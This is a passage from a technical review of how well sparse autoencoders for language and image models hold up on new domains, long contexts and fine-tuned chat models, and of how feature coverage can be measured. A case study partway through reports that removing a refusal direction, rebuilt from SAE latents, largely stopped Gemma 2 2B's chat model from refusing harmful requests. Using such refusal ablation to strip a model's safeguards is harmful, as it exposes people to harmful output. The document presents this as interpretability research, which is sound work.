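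*Resurrecting the Salmon* takes that approach with medical text. It compares JumpReLU SAEs trained on medical text, for layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same widths. The medical SAEs had about 15–20% higher variance explained at every L0, and higher loss recovered. The paper computes variance explained from the variance of the error, which ignores constant offsets. If medical text introduced a constant offset into the Gemma Scope reconstructions, the true gap would be larger.

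The paper also looked for signs of missing latents by fitting a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the activation. If the map predicts well, the error still contains directions that the SAE could in principle have represented. The Gemma Scope errors were easier to predict than the medical SAEs' errors. Shrinkage, which makes every reconstruction too short by the same factor, would also make the error predictable, but both sets of SAEs had almost none. The greater predictability of the Gemma Scope errors fits the results from SAE Boost, where a few extra directions captured much of the error on a new domain.

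But the two sets of SAEs differ in more than their training text. The medical SAEs trained on 49 million tokens, while the Gemma Scope SAEs trained on at least 80 times as many. The medical SAEs also used a different sparsity penalty, which pulled L0 towards a chosen target. And the medical text consists almost entirely of exam questions in a single format, so some of the improvement may come from the format rather than the medical content.

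Another problem is that the training data and the interpretability evaluation data must overlap almost completely, since each contains 49 million tokens from a medical corpus of roughly 50 million. If the reconstruction scores come from the same text, they favour the medical SAEs, which were trained on it. The advantage would be greatest for the widest SAEs, which have about a million latents and only about 49 training tokens per latent.

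Work on training data suggests that this is too little for the wide SAEs. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov varied the number of distinct activations while keeping total training fixed, by repeating smaller sets more often. On web text, an SAE with about 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million distinct activations to come within 0.005 of its best variance explained, and one with about 128,000 needed 160 to 320 million.

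In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to its final quality with much less data than the full budget, but the latents kept changing. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict one-to-one match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. A specialised SAE trained on a small corpus can therefore have a good reconstruction score even if most of its latents would be different with more data.

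*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) has a cleaner design because the training text is the only planned difference between its SAEs. It trains one set on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia in 21 languages, with the same architecture and settings and 2.1 billion tokens each. The multilingual SAEs gave better control over the language in which Gemma 2 9B answered, and higher-quality output. The gains on Llama-3.1-8B were smaller. However, the outcome measured is task performance, which doesn't show how much reconstruction improved.

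### Better reconstruction without new latents

An experiment on Gemma 2B suggests that a better score on a domain may not mean better coverage of its concepts. The experiment used textbooks on single subjects, such as high-school biology or college mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. It compared three ways to get an SAE for each subject: fine-tuning a general SAE, training a small SAE from scratch, and training a small SAE on the general SAE's error, as in SAE Boost.

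Fine-tuning and training from scratch did slightly better at restoring the language model's predictions. But fine-tuning hardly changed the encoder. The same texts activated each latent most strongly, so a person reading them would interpret every latent as before. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed physics textbooks better but gained no recognisable latent for physics. It seems to have adjusted many existing latents slightly.

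The SAEs trained on the error scored a little worse, but their latents were less similar to the general SAE's and activated more rarely on ordinary web text. Two of the researchers also rated 100 latents from each of the two small mathematics SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. They judged the latents from the SAE trained on the error to be more specific to mathematics, and got a similar result for biology. Choosing a method by prediction loss would therefore have favored the one with fewer new latents.

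The small corpora may partly explain this. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues fine-tuned on a billion tokens per domain, at least 100 times as many, and the collapse on general text shows that their SAE's weights changed a lot. Even so, no one could tell what fine-tuning had done to the SAE without inspecting its latents one by one.

### Training on the model's own output

If unfamiliar text is the problem, one solution might be to train SAEs on text that the language model itself generates. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had each model generate text from only the token that marks the start of a text. They trained TopK SAEs on this text and compared them with SAEs trained on the Pile and on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. For each model, they changed only the training text and kept the SAE design, settings and number of training tokens the same.

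They expected latents to be less reproducible when SAEs were trained on text outside the model's own distribution. They trained each SAE from two random starts and counted matching latents, using Delisle and Tan's similarity threshold of 0.7. On Pythia 2.8B, a base model, 29% of latents had a match when the SAEs were trained on the model's own output, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers. On Pythia 1.4B, two of the three collections had nearly the same match rate as the model's own output, about 71%.

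The model's own output did not have the expected advantage over web text. It gave fewer matches than the Pile in all five models tested, and fewer than FineWeb in four. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models have learned, while the generated text may not be. The first tokens of their Gemma texts, for instance, covered only 0.4% of the model's vocabulary.

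Cho and colleagues also tested the SAEs on corpora they were not trained on, including OpenWebText and a collection of simple children's stories. SAEs trained on FineWeb raised the prediction loss more than those trained on the model's own output, and their quality varied more between corpora. SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on the model's own output. SAEs trained on different collections of general text can therefore transfer differently. The FineWeb SAEs transferred worse even though their latents were usually more reproducible.

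Another of their measures counts a latent as "fake" if it activates on more than 10% of a sample of random tokens. SAEs trained on the model's own output had fewer fake latents in five of seven models, but the differences were very small. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ratios work out to about 68 fake latents out of 16,384, compared with 88 for the Pile. On GPT-2, the difference is about half a latent.

The test text can also be a model's own output. *SAEPO* (2026) uses an SAE trained on FineWeb-Edu to guide the further training of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and code, without adapting the SAE to either. On the base model's solutions, the average cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions was 0.957 for mathematics and 0.952 for code. The paper concludes that a general SAE gives consistent representations across tasks.

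That result is compatible with the large losses on chemistry and Russian. At a cosine similarity of 0.957, the reconstruction misses at least 8.4% of an activation's squared length. In the earlier hypothetical corpus, activations had a mean squared length of 300 but a variance of only 40. Missing 8.4% of 300 is an error of about 25, so the SAE would explain only 37% of the variance.

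## Released SAEs run on longer texts, other domains and fine-tuned models

Developers of public SAE collections have also tested finished SAEs on longer texts, unfamiliar domains and fine-tuned models. These tests cover more SAEs than the controlled experiments and are closer to how researchers use SAEs. But most have no control, such as a second SAE trained on the new data, and several changed two things at once, so the results show how a metric changed but rarely identify the cause.

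### Texts longer than the training contexts

In 2024, researchers ran public SAEs for GPT-2 small on 1,024-token texts from OpenWebText. The SAEs had been trained on texts from the same source that were only 128 tokens long. They worked normally up to position 128, but after that reconstruction error, L0 and delta loss all rose sharply. The early layers were affected most. The first-layer SAE failed soon after position 128, while the last-layer SAE still worked well up to about position 200.

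The error at late positions may come from the way GPT-2 represents position. It can't come from larger activations, because activations at late positions were slightly smaller. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and the SAEs never trained on the vectors for positions beyond 128. The input to the first layer is just the sum of these two vectors, so an unfamiliar position vector probably explains most of the error there. In later layers, the activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is only a small part of them, so the researchers doubted that it explains much of the error.

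The effect on tasks also depended on the layer. In the Children's Book Test, a model fills in a missing word after reading 20 sentences of a story, a passage longer than the SAEs' training contexts. GPT-2 small answered 41.9% of 1,000 questions correctly. With reconstructed activations in an early layer, it got almost none right, while in the later layers it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. On LAMBADA, a similar test with shorter passages, early-layer SAEs did little harm and late-layer SAEs did more, so choosing a layer by its results on short passages would have led to poor results on long ones.

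The Llama Scope SAEs held up much better over the same relative increase in length, from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, with the 12% rise in error and small rise in L0 already described. Llama Scope also reports that the decline had levelled off by the end of the documents. One likely reason is that Llama 3.1 encodes position only inside the attention mechanism. It does not add position vectors to its activations, so a late position does not introduce a new direction for the SAE to reconstruct. The GPT-2 result is therefore a poor guide to newer models.

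The 12% rise in MSE comes from comparing the ends of long documents from one benchmark with ordinary training text, so it reflects a change in the kind of text as well as in length. The starts of the same documents would have been a better baseline. Variance explained could also have stayed the same despite the rise in MSE.

Error depends on token position even within the training length, where there is no distribution shift. Lieberum and colleagues measured this in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with separate SAEs for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Error rose steeply over the first few tokens in all three. For attention, it was almost flat after 100 tokens. For the feed-forward block, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. For the residual stream, it kept rising and levelled off more slowly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that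 attention does more processing when there is more preceding text, while feed-forward blocks mostly process short local patterns. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear pattern.

A residual-stream SAE would have a lower average error on short excerpts than on long ones, because the first 100 tokens are easier to reconstruct and make up 78% of a 128-token excerpt but only 10% of a 1,024-token one. To measure the effect of contexts longer than those used in training, an evaluator needs to compare the error at late positions with the error near the end of the training length, not with an average that includes the easier early tokens.

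### Why mathematics scores best and Europarl worst

Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that, in their results on the Pile, delta loss is low on mathematics because the text is formulaic and high on Europarl because the training data is mostly English. The mathematics result may reflect the language model more than the SAE. In formulaic text, the template often determines the next token, so the model can predict it confidently even from a damaged activation. Delta loss would then be low even if the SAE reconstructed the activations badly. Measuring FVU on the same problems would help to show whether the reconstruction was good, since FVU doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

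Training on mostly English text is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the Europarl result. If it were enough to cause trouble, the Llama Scope SAE should have struggled with Russian too, but it explained almost as much variance there as on general text. The two results also use different metrics. The same reconstruction error may harm predictions more in one language than another, which would change delta loss but not variance explained. Training a second SAE on multilingual text and comparing it with the original on Europarl could settle the question.

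### Chat models look close by delta loss and less close by FVU

Gemma Scope compared the base model's SAEs with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using 1,024 of the tuned model's responses. The base model's SAEs did almost as well by delta loss, but the gap was wider by FVU.

Both kinds of SAE reconstructed the same activations, so a difference in the baseline can't explain this disagreement. The base SAEs must have missed more of each activation without harming the predictions much more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. The base SAEs would miss the new features, which would raise FVU more than delta loss.

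The control is limited because the tuned model's SAEs were trained on the same documents as the base SAEs, with chat formatting added, rather than on conversations. The comparison therefore isolates the change of model fairly well, but both kinds of SAE were working on unfamiliar text. An SAE trained on real conversations might have performed better than both. In the earlier experiment on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the training text affected reconstruction of the refusal direction more than the model did.

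Differences in activation norm don't seem to explain the gap. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the tuned model's activations to match the base model's average norm. L0 fell, as expected when activations shrink and thresholds stay fixed, but the trade-off between L0 and error became very slightly worse.

Delta loss also means something different on a model's own responses than on text it didn't write. The responses were sampled at a temperature of 1, so the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the next token. Expected delta loss on the responses therefore equals the KL divergence and can't be negative, though it can be on users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss on prompts. Their explanation is that instruction tuning rewards good responses and doesn't train the model to predict what users will ask. An SAE that removes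 some effects of the tuning could then make the model better at predicting prompts while changing its behaviour.

The same problem affects the Llama Scope test, in which one SAE raised the loss less on the chat model (0.090) than on the base model (0.162). The test used 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT, so Llama had written none of the text. Llama Scope suggests that the smaller increase reflects the robustness of chat tasks, but some of the SAE's errors may also have improved predictions of text Llama didn't write, partly cancelling the harm. Measuring the KL divergence on the same conversations would avoid this problem.

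He and colleagues tested 64 residual-stream SAEs in this way, two for each layer. Delta loss and L0 did not get significantly worse except in the last layer, where both SAEs did worse. They did not investigate the cause. The last layer's activations feed directly into the choice of the next token, and fine-tuning may change them more than activations in other layers.

A more recent test also found poor transfer in a model's last layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a Qwen Scope SAE for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the instruction-tuned version. On 549 questions that the model had refused or answered wrongly, the SAE had an average explained variance of 0.50 and a cosine similarity of 0.72. An earlier check gave higher scores, 0.82 and 0.90, but it had mistakenly used activations from four layers earlier, which the SAE wasn't trained on.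 A high score therefore doesn't confirm that an SAE was given the right activations.

Measuring how much fine-tuning contributed to the score of 0.50 would require the SAE's score on the base model, at the same layer and on the same questions. The paper relies instead on a causal test, in which changing selected latents had the intended effect on the model's answer in all 30 cases. A few latents can evidently remain useful for controlling a model even when the SAE reconstructs its activations poorly.

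Inserting an SAE also changes a model's later activations. In the GPT-2 study, replacing one layer's activations with SAE reconstructions usually caused the SAEs for later layers to activate more latents, and replacing an early layer's activations tended to increase the later SAEs' error. When SAEs are inserted in several layers at once, all but the first therefore run on shifted activations.

### Separating the change of text from the change of model

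In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) changed the text and the model one at a time. They trained their own TopK SAEs, with 65,536 latents and 100 active, on three layers of each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They measured FVU first on the base model with general text, then on the base model with conversations, and then on the chat model with the same conversations.

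Switching from general text to conversations raised FVU by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the change of text accounted for roughly two thirds of the total increase. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. From an FVU of 0.20, a 5% rise could mean 0.25 or 0.21. The split might also change if the model were switched first, but the experiment did not test the chat model on general text.

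The Qwen2.5 SAEs showed almost no deterioration at any step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If they are right, the difference between a base model and a chat model depends partly on the base model's training data, and results from one model family may not carry over to another.

They also trained SAEs directly on the chat models and conversations. The base SAEs' FVU was about 9% worse than that of the chat SAEs, even though the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data. With equal training data, the gap might have been larger.

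### Whether latents keep their meaning after fine-tuning

An earlier post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) also found that base SAEs usually transfer to chat models. Galichin and colleagues say the post attributed this to the similarity of the two models' activations, an explanation they consider incomplete. When they ran identical text through both models, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They propose that the SAE's latents remain relevant on these tokens but activate in different contexts or with different strengths, which they call feature drift.

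They tested the idea on those divergent tokens with two ratios. The first, the explained ratio, divides the SAE's error on the chat model's activation by the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\text{ER}=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\rVert_2^2}$$

In practice, they averaged both parts. A value below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The second metric, the intersection ratio, is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which corresponds to about 18 to 67 shared latents if each model has 100 active.

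These results show that the old dictionary can describe much of what changed, using partly different latents, but they are weaker evidence that the latents kept their meaning. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by 20% of their squared length, so any SAE whose error is smaller than that has an explained ratio below 1. The intersection ratio could also be low because a small change can move latents near the TopK cut-off into or out of the code. Galichin and colleagues argue that poor representation can't explain the low overlap because FVU rose so little. But they measured FVU on all tokens of conversations, and the overlap only on divergent tokens of general text.

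Their case study on refusal provides more direct evidence. They estimated the direction that controls refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and tried to rebuild it from 64 latents of the base SAE. They selected latents that activated more on harmful than on harmless requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five latents appeared in both sets. They then removed each rebuilt direction from the chat model as it responded to 100 harmful requests, and added it as the model responded to 100 harmless ones.

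| Model used to select the latents | Share of refusal direction missing | Safe responses after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 74% | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 88% | About 70% | Under 5% |

Before the removal, all responses to the harmful requests were safe. Removing the latents selected in the chat model weakened refusal about as much as removing the full refusal direction, so some latents from the base SAE matter for refusal. Fine-tuning seems to have given them a role they did not have before. Part of the difference between the two sets of latents could come from the prompts, because the chat model received its usual chat format and the base model received a plain one.

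The experiment can't rule out that fine-tuning created new features, because a base SAE can describe an activation only with its existing latents, and anything new ends up in its error. The 64 latents left out 74% of the refusal direction. Some of that may be spread over other latents, and some may be new. Galichin and colleagues cite work that trained one dictionary on both versions of a model and found features specific to the tuned version, such as features for using tools. Fine-tuning probably both reuses existing features and creates new ones, but nobody has measured the proportions.

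Drift matters even when an SAE reconstructs well. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. If they do this with the base model, the label may be wrong for the chat model, and neither FVU nor delta loss would reveal the error. Researchers can check the label simply by rerunning the SAE on the chat model's own data and reading the new examples.

### The newer collections and what they leave out

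Google's second SAE collection makes transfer less important for its own models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes chat versions of the SAEs for all five sizes of Gemma 3 it covers. These start from the base SAEs and are trained further on the chat model's responses to prompts from two public collections of conversations. Unlike the chat SAEs in the first Gemma Scope, they were therefore trained on both the chat model's activations and conversational text.

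*Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists SAEs for seven models, but only those for Qwen3.5-27B come from an instruction-tuned model. Users who study instruction-tuned models therefore mostly have to rely on SAEs trained on base models transferring to them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but trains them on educational web pages, which differ from the text these models normally handle.

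| Collection | Training text | Left out | SAEs for chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 4–16 billion tokens like Gemma 1's training data | Start, end and padding tokens | Three layers of Gemma 2 9B |
| Llama Scope | SlimPajama, a public collection | Start and end tokens | None |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Text like Gemma 3's training data | Start, end and padding tokens | All models covered |
| Qwen Scope | 0.5 billion tokens of the Qwen models' training data, according to Alibaba Cloud | Activations with very large norms | Qwen3.5-27B only |

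The exclusions make published scores hard to compare, because massive activations often fall on the tokens that some collections leave out. Other researchers can easily identify special tokens and exclude them too. Qwen Scope's filter is harder to reproduce because, as Delisle and Tan note, its developers do not specify the threshold. An outside evaluator therefore has to guess which activations the SAE should be able to handle. The share of activations above any threshold may also change on a chat model or an unusual corpus, so evaluators should report that share along with the score.

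McDougall and colleagues measured their SAEs' reconstruction on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from the same distribution as the training text. Google DeepMind (2025) presents these SAEs as a tool for work on jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. Jailbreak prompts are often deliberately unlike ordinary text, so the published scores may be a poor guide to how well the SAEs reconstruct activations on them.

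Outside researchers can test these SAEs on jailbreaks, but measuring the size of the shift is harder. The training text for both Gemma Scope collections and Qwen Scope is proprietary, so researchers have to use a public corpus as the baseline, and that corpus already differs somewhat from the training text. Of the four collections, only Llama Scope was trained on text that is public. Anyone can compute its scores on that text, SlimPajama, and on new data with the same code, exclusions and definition of variance explained.

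## Methods for measuring which features an SAE covers

Feature coverage is the share of a specified set of concepts for which an SAE has a usable latent or small group of latents. A researcher who wants to use a public SAE on chemistry papers or court rulings mainly needs to know whether it has latents for the concepts in those texts. Coverage is harder to measure than reconstruction because someone has to decide which concepts to look for and what counts as finding one.

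### Why reconstruction hides rare concepts

An SAE with an error of 12 on activations with a variance of 40 explains 0.70 of the variance. Suppose a concept is present on one token in 100,000, where it adds a component of squared length 20, equal to half the variance, in a direction of its own. If the SAE misses this component completely, the average error rises by 20/100,000, or 0.0002, and variance explained falls from 0.70 to 0.699995.

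An SAE that missed a thousand such concepts would still score 0.695, a drop of 0.005. That is about a tenth of the difference in score between Llama-3.1-8B SAEs trained on mathematics and those trained on Python code. A larger test sample would make the score more precise, but the drop would be just as small.

The same concept matters more on a specialised corpus. If it is present on one token in 100 there and the variance is still 40, missing it lowers variance explained by 0.005. But the score can't show which concept is missing, or whether a missing concept caused the drop.

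### Dead latents and firing frequencies

The simplest check is to run the SAE on a sample of text and count how often each latent activates, which requires no labels or list of concepts. The average firing rate is L0 divided by the width, so the latents in a Llama Scope SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50 fire on an average of one token in 655. A latent for the concept in the example would fire about 150 times less often.

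The number of latents counted as dead depends heavily on how many tokens are sampled. If a latent fires on a share *r* of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the probability that it never fires in *N* tokens is about $e^{-rN}$. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, and He and colleagues use 100,000. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAEs for image generators, uses the last 256,000 tokens of training.

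| Latent's firing rate | Counted as dead, 100,000 tokens | Counted as dead, 256,000 tokens | Counted as dead, 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 8% | Almost never |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 77% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 97% | 37% |

Rare concepts also tend to cluster in a few documents, so the chance that a working latent stays inactive is even higher than these figures.

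Truly dead latents limit coverage, because the number of concepts with their own latent can't exceed the number of live latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no measures to prevent it. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that latents die because of the training process and not just because the data lacks variety, so a high number of dead latents doesn't mean that the training text lacked concepts. They trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 1,024 features, with 16 present in each activation. Few latents died when the features' directions were independent, but a TopK SAE without an auxiliary loss lost over 95% of its latents when the directions shared a large common component, even though each activation still contained 16 features.

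A low count of dead latents doesn't guarantee good coverage either, because live latents can duplicate one another or activate on nothing recognisable. The count is most useful for comparing a new corpus with the reference text, using the same number of tokens for each. If few latents remain active on the new corpus and FVU is higher, the SAE is probably reconstructing the new text with a small number of general latents.

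### What 0.5% coverage means in D-Scope

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two image generators and compared variance explained with two measures of how much of the dictionary is in use. The table shows four of their TopK SAEs for the generator Nitro-1-PixArt. Each has 18,432 latents, with 64 active at a time. The four differ in layer and in whether the decoder bias started at zero or at the mean activation.

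| Layer | Initial decoder bias | Variance explained | Utilisation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Zero | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | Mean activation | 0.9997 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 26 | Zero | 0.9428 | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| 26 | Mean activation | 0.9450 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The first SAE reconstructs its activations almost perfectly with about 280 of its latents. The SAE at layer 26 explains less variance but uses far more of its dictionary. Both differences were in the same direction in all 30 comparisons between these two layers.

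However, coverage here is a share of sampled latents, not of concepts. Xu and colleagues sampled 184 latents from each SAE and counted those that activated on at least 64 of 1,000 images. A coverage of 0.5% therefore means that one of the 184 latents passed, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. Latents for rare concepts can also fail the test even if they work perfectly. For example, a latent that activated on every image of a lighthouse and no others would fail if lighthouses appeared in only 5% of the images.

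The threshold suits Xu and colleagues' purpose of finding latents with enough example images to match against a text query. But coverage depends heavily on the number of images. At layer 14 of the same generator, a TopK SAE had coverage of 39.7% on 1,000 images. When they required 64 activations among 10,000 images instead, 67.3% of all its latents qualified.

Utilisation is the share of latents that activated in the last 256,000 training tokens, so it too depends on the sample and doesn't describe held-out images. Coverage can therefore exceed utilisation, as in the third row.

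The 0.9997 score may also be inflated, because Xu and colleagues pool all the numbers in all the activations and measure their variance around a single overall mean. If every activation contains the same large component, differences between that component's coordinates count as variance, and reproducing them raises the SAE's score. The comparison still shows that an SAE can score almost perfectly with very few latents in use, but it doesn't show how many visual concepts the SAE has missed.

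### Checking single latents against a list of concepts

Measuring coverage of concepts requires a list of them, with examples where each is present and where it is absent. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 such tasks with yes-or-no labels, on properties such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task they fitted a logistic classifier to every latent separately and kept the best result:

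$$\text{probe loss} = \min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\log s(wz_i+b) + (1-y)\log\bigl(1-s(wz_i+b)\bigr)\right]$$

Here *y* is the label (1 or 0), *z* is the latent's score, *w* and *b* are the classifier's two learned parameters, and *s* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If half the examples are positive, a classifier that predicts 0.5 for every example has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, while the loss of a perfect classifier approaches 0.

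In GPT-2 small, wider SAEs generally had lower probe loss. Raising the number of active latents lowered the loss at first and then increased it. In GPT-4, the loss kept falling during training even though the SAE was not trained on the labels. Gao and colleagues consider the test's main limitation to be its strong assumptions about which features are natural. An SAE could do well on all 61 tasks and still lack most of the features the model represents, or do badly because the model's features differ from the ones tested.

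A latent can also do well on this test but be of no use in practice. The classifier uses the latent's score before TopK selects the active latents, so the latent may never appear in the final code. Running the same classifier on that code would show whether someone reading it could find the concept.

Choosing the best of many latents can produce false successes too. If 16 million latents had random scores, about 170 of them would perfectly separate ten positive examples from ten negative ones by chance, since the classifier can use any cut-off in either direction. A domain expert may only have time to label a few dozen examples, so the best latent has to be checked on examples that weren't used to choose it.

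Researchers can avoid the problem of choosing the list of features by using a model trained on board game transcripts, because they can compute the true state of the board after every move and derive a complete set of board properties that the model needs to track. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites work by Karvonen and colleagues that used this setting to measure what proportion of the true features SAEs learn. This method still assumes that the model represents the board in the researcher's terms. The model might track whether a piece belongs to the player to move, rather than the piece's colour.

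For ordinary text, both the list of features and the negative examples have to come from the domain under study. Suppose a researcher tests whether an SAE has a latent for beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The sample has 100 tokens about beta blockers and 900 about other things, and one latent activates on all medical text.

| Source of the 900 negative examples | False activations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
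|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text, 1% medical | 9 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Medical text | 900 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The SAE appears to cover beta blockers when the negative examples come from general text, but negative examples from medical text show that the latent doesn't distinguish one drug from another. A researcher studying medical text would care about the second result.

### A concept's frequency and the size of the dictionary

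In 2024, researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model from Anthropic, and searched for latents that represented particular concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether the explanation specifically named the concept as the most important part. Mentioning mid-20th-century physicists wasn't enough, though adding "especially Richard Feynman" made an explanation just specific enough to count.

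The largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them. The SAE therefore lacked latents for some things the model evidently knew.

The researchers then compared coverage with how often each concept's name appeared in text resembling the training data. They used 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. For each SAE, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was slightly below

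$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of live latents put the results for the three SAEs on roughly the same S-shaped curve. By this rule, finding a latent for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

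If the rule holds for other models, an SAE with 32,768 live latents has an even chance of covering a concept that appears about once in 33,000 tokens. The concept in the first example appears once in 100,000 tokens, which is three times too rare for an even chance. On a corpus where it appears once in 1,000 tokens, an SAE with only about 1,000 latents might learn it. This is consistent with the success of SAE Boost's small second SAE on specialised text.

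The frequencies behind this rule come from searching for a word with a space on each side, so the count for "lead" includes uses that have nothing to do with the metal. The SAEs' training text was also very similar to the model's, so the experiment can't show whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's matters. The distinction is important for new domains because training on domain text could add a latent for a concept that was rare only in the SAE's training text. If the concept was also very rare in the model's training text, the model may have no representation of it for any SAE to find.

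A count of live latents can't show whether a larger SAE covers new concepts or splits the same ones into more specific latents. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, while the two larger ones had two and eleven, each more specific. But the larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

The absence of a dedicated latent doesn't prove that the information is missing. The researchers point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A search for single latents would miss features that a small group of latents represents together.

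Finding a latent with the right name can overstate what an SAE covers. One latent that activates most strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge also activates weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, argues that the bridge is irrelevant to most of this latent's activations, and that naming latents after their strongest examples gives false confidence. Automatic explanations can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well.

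The opposite error, in which a latent doesn't activate when its concept is present, is harder to measure. The researchers couldn't find an unbiased way to generate text about a given concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents in each language. A similar test works well for new data, measuring how many examples of the concept from the new corpus activate the latent.

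Before running such tests, a researcher can estimate which concepts the SAE will miss by counting how often each concept on the domain list appears in the SAE's training text. A concept's frequency in the new corpus shows how much a gap matters there, but it had no influence on training. The count is possible only when the training text is public, as it is for Llama Scope.

### What the reconstruction error contains

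Concept lists can't reveal a gap that nobody thought to test. The reconstruction error is another place to look, because it contains everything the SAE failed to capture. Engels and colleagues split it into two parts. As in the test on medical text, they used linear regression to find the matrix *B* that best predicts the error *e* from the activation *x*:

$$e_{\text{linear}} = Bx, \qquad e_{\text{nonlinear}} = e - Bx$$

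A missing latent should mostly add to the linear part of the SAE's error. Suppose the model represents a feature along a unit vector *d*, nearly perpendicular to its other features, and the SAE has no latent for it. The error then contains the component of the activation *x* along *d*, $(d \cdot x)\,d$. This is a linear function of *x*, so a single matrix can predict it on every token.

Engels and colleagues ran the regression on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations from the Pile. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct, and tested the predictions on held-out activations. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They also checked that the regression wasn't mostly undoing shrinkage.

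The nonlinear part of the error, as a fraction of the total variance, is the SAE's FVU multiplied by the share of the error that the regression can't predict. If an SAE leaves 0.20 of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts 40% of the error, the linear part is 0.08 and the nonlinear part is 0.12.

In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, wider SAEs with a similar L0 had a smaller linear part of the error, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues infer that features without a latent contribute to the linear part, since that part shrinks as an SAE learns more features. They don't attribute all of the linear part to missing features. When they extrapolated the total error to very large widths, it levelled off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain however many latents an SAE had.

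They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well and had less interpretable latents than the other, which is expected if the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. The nonlinear part still affects the model's predictions, since both parts raised the prediction loss in proportion to their size.

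When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for better codes, the nonlinear part of the error fell only slightly. This suggests that most of it doesn't come from the encoder selecting the wrong latents, which produces errors that no single matrix can predict. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that the error seems to level off above zero as SAEs get larger, and suggested that some of the activation might be unstructured noise, but neither group determined what the nonlinear part is.

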